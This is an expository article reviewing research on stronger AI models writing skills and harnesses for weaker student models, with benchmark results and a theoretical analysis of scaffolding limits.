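In Student-Aware Teaching, the teacher studies the student before writing a skill. The teacher records how often the student succeeds at each kind of task and keeps a list of hypotheses about why it fails. It tests these hypotheses with probes, versions of a task that differ in one property, such as the number of items in stock.

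In one experiment, Qwen3-14B taught Qwen3-8B. The student had twice run out of actions on inventory tasks. A probe showed that it succeeded with two items and failed with five or more, so the teacher wrote a skill that starts with a single query for the whole stock. The student solved 91.7% of inventory tests with the teacher's skills and 8.3% without them. A second teacher saw the student's failed runs but kept no record of the student and ran no probes. Its plan checked the stock one item at a time, and the student solved none of the tests.

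A skill joins the student's library only if it helps on practice tasks of the same kind, P_s. The test is

$$\hat{U}(s) = \frac{1}{|P_s|}\sum_{x \in P_s}\big[\,Y(x, \{s\}) - Y(x, \varnothing)\,\big]$$

where Y is 1 if the student solves task x and 0 if it fails, with skill s or with no skill. The student solved three of four practice tasks with the first inventory skill and none without it, so the skill scored 0.75. Any score above zero was enough. The test was often thin, since in the main experiment eight of the twelve skills whose full text Liu and Wu analysed had passed on the strength of a single task.

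In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four separate runs. The table shows the percentage of test attempts that succeeded.

| Kind of task | No skill | Teacher that does not study the student | Teacher that does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | 53.1 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| Inventory | 70.8 | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| Arithmetic | 80.2 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Python code | 92.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
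| Chains of file operations | 78.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| All | 75.0 | 81.0 | 86.5 |

Studying the student added 5.4 points on average, mostly on tasks where the limits of the harness matter. It did not help with arithmetic, where the student mainly needs the right formula. The gain ranged from 0.8 to 10.0 points across the four runs, and results in this set-up also vary a good deal by chance. In a control, Liu and Wu falsely described the student to the teacher as either a frontier model or a tiny one. None of the 48 skills the teacher then wrote passed the test, so the student worked with the same six generic skills every time, yet its final score ranged from 71.7% to 82.5%. The failure of all 48 skills suggests that a teacher needs a roughly accurate picture of its student, though both descriptions were extreme.

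Even the teacher that did not study the student had read its failures, so a better comparison with unadapted material comes from an experiment where two students swapped the skill libraries that Sonnet 5 had written for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 79.2% with no skills, 83.3% with the skills written for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.3% with its own. Gemini scored 87.5% with no skills, 90.0% with DeepSeek's and 93.3% with its own. The swapped skills therefore gave DeepSeek about 30% of the gain it got from its own, and gave Gemini about 40%.

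A stronger teacher added little in the one test that directly compared who wrote the skills. Over 72 attempts per condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 72.2% of the time with no skills, 81.9% with skills it wrote from its own failures and 83.3% with skills written by Sonnet 5. The last two differ by a single attempt. The student's experience of its own limits therefore helped far more in this test than the teacher's greater ability, although one small test cannot rule out a larger difference between the two sets of skills.

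The method also needs a student that is neither too weak nor too strong. Qwen3-1.7B scored 11.7% with and without teaching, because it could not carry out the procedures. GPT-5.4-mini started at 88.9%, and both kinds of teacher raised it to 90.6%.

How the skills reach the student also matters. Qwen3-8B never opened a skill in 120 attempts when it had to choose them itself, but gained 15 points when a program picked them by task type. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.3 points when it chose and lost 14.2 when a program put the whole library in its prompt. Weaker models may be worse at ignoring advice they don't need. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that could find only general-purpose skills that did not fit the tasks. A Kimi model and a Qwen model scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than they did without skills, while Claude scored 3 points higher.

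### A harness written by a stronger model

A teacher can also take work away from the student instead of explaining it. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked eight models to write a harness of prompts and code around GPT-5.4-mini. Each author received 195 solved questions, 5% of the total, and could revise its harness as often as it liked before the final test on 3,900 questions. (The 195 appear to be among the 3,900, which would inflate the scores slightly.)

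The questions came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. BigToM tests whether a model can tell what a character believes or will do after a change the character may or may not have seen. Hi-ToM covers nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is. MMToM-QA questions are about a person's goal or belief, given a record of their actions, and MuMA-ToM questions are about several people who interact.

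GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% with a plain prompt and 76.3% across all the harnesses. The best harness, by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%, and the unaided GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. The table shows accuracy by benchmark in per cent. The last column is the average share of questions that the harnesses answered in code without calling the student.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Its own harness | GPT-5.5's harnesses | Human-designed harness | Answered by code |
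|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 95 | 94 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 64.9 | 80.3 | 87 | 51 |
| MMToM-QA | 41.2 | 61.9 | 84.2 | 98 | 44 |
| MuMA-ToM | 46.9 | 47.4 | 85.7 | 96 | 36 |

The starting scores look too low to reflect the student's ability. BigToM and MMToM-QA offer two options, so guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 98% on MuMA-ToM with a plain prompt, also got only 49% on BigToM. The plain prompt probably didn't make clear how to read or answer some of the questions. All the harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini contained code to extract the answer in the required form, and 79% had rules for questions that ask for the least likely option rather than the most likely. Some of the gain therefore came from fixing a bad prompt.

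The ability of the model writing the harness mattered much more than it did for skills. Harnesses written by GPT-5.4-mini, the student, averaged 68.1%, and those by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%, so the student could get about half of the gain without help. About 60% of that half came from BigToM, and almost none came from MuMA-ToM. Harnesses by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% at its highest. The number of times a model tested its harness had almost no relation to the result.

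The four benchmarks differ in how far a program can replace judgement. A BigToM story usually reveals whether the character saw the change, so a few rules cover nearly every case. For example, if someone swaps the milk while the barista is looking away, the barista still thinks the old milk is there. In Hi-ToM, a program can track who was in the room when an object moved, but this becomes harder as beliefs nest. With the eight strongest harnesses, accuracy was 99.9% on plain questions about where an object is and 70.0% on beliefs nested four deep, and deception lowered it further. On MMToM-QA, accuracy was 68% on the hardest kind of question about goals. No simple rule can infer a person's goal from an ambiguous set of actions, so the harness has to leave the question to the student.

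Harnesses that answered more questions with code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), while the amount of code hardly mattered. The rules also have to be right, because a single logical error in one could lower a benchmark's score by tens of points. One of GPT-5.4-mini's own harnesses answered 75% of the questions with code and scored 74.9%, while one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46% with code and scored 87.0%.

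A harness can do more harm to a student that already does well. Qian and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1% with the harness, but 96% of that gain came from BigToM. In 9 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks, Gemini did worse with the harness than without it.

### Whether the student has learned anything

In some of these runs, GPT-5.4-mini did almost none of the work. One harness written by Opus 4.7 answered practically every question with code and scored 87.9%. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with another model would hardly have changed that score. In such a case, Opus 4.7 has transferred its ability to a program rather than to GPT-5.4-mini.

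Qian and colleagues describe the author of a harness as a "compiler of task competence", and argue that finding rules in the questions is a real skill and not cheating. That is fair, and a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to care which part of the system produced them. But the combined score is a poor measure of how much the student improved. A direct measure would be the student's accuracy on the questions it answered itself, with and without the harness's prompts. Written skills are different, because the student has to read and carry out the instructions. The functions in *SKILL-DISCO* fall in between, since the student chooses which to call and code does the rest.

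Many harnesses leave every small decision to the model and only organise the calls. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, asked whether a model could do such a harness's work itself. In their theoretical example, the task is to decide whether a route leads from one place to another on a map of N places joined by one-way roads. The model answers only the easy question of whether a road runs from u to v. The harness keeps a list of the places reached so far, calls the model to check for roads out of each, and adds any new places it finds. This always gives the right answer and takes at most N² calls.

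Gai and colleagues prove that a model cannot do this alone on every map if it has a fixed number of layers, a size that grows only polynomially with the map, and a chain of thought of logarithmic length. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems, including this one, are out of reach for circuits of fixed depth. Without a chain of thought, such a model is no more powerful than one of these circuits. A short chain does not help, because with an alphabet of k symbols and an input of length n, the number of possible chains is only about

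$$k^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{\,c\log_2 k}$$

where c is a constant, and a circuit of reasonable size can check them all at once.

The theorem concerns a model trained to imitate the harness, but the same limit applies to a student that reads a fixed skill, because the skill is only more input to the same network. Even a perfect description of the search would not let the student carry it out in a few steps. The student would have to write the search out at length, which the theorem allows and reasoning models routinely do. In an experiment on 20-step arithmetic problems, a small transformer that had learned to write only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a harness, while one that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well without the harness as with it.

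The same gap appeared when Gai and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on records of a harness solving competition mathematics problems. The harness has the model write many solutions and merge them in groups until one is left. With 85 calls per problem, the model solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% in a single attempt. After fine-tuning on full records of these runs, it solved about 36% in one pass. Giving the training method more adjustable weights added 2.2 points, and switching to a student with 4 billion weights closed the gap.
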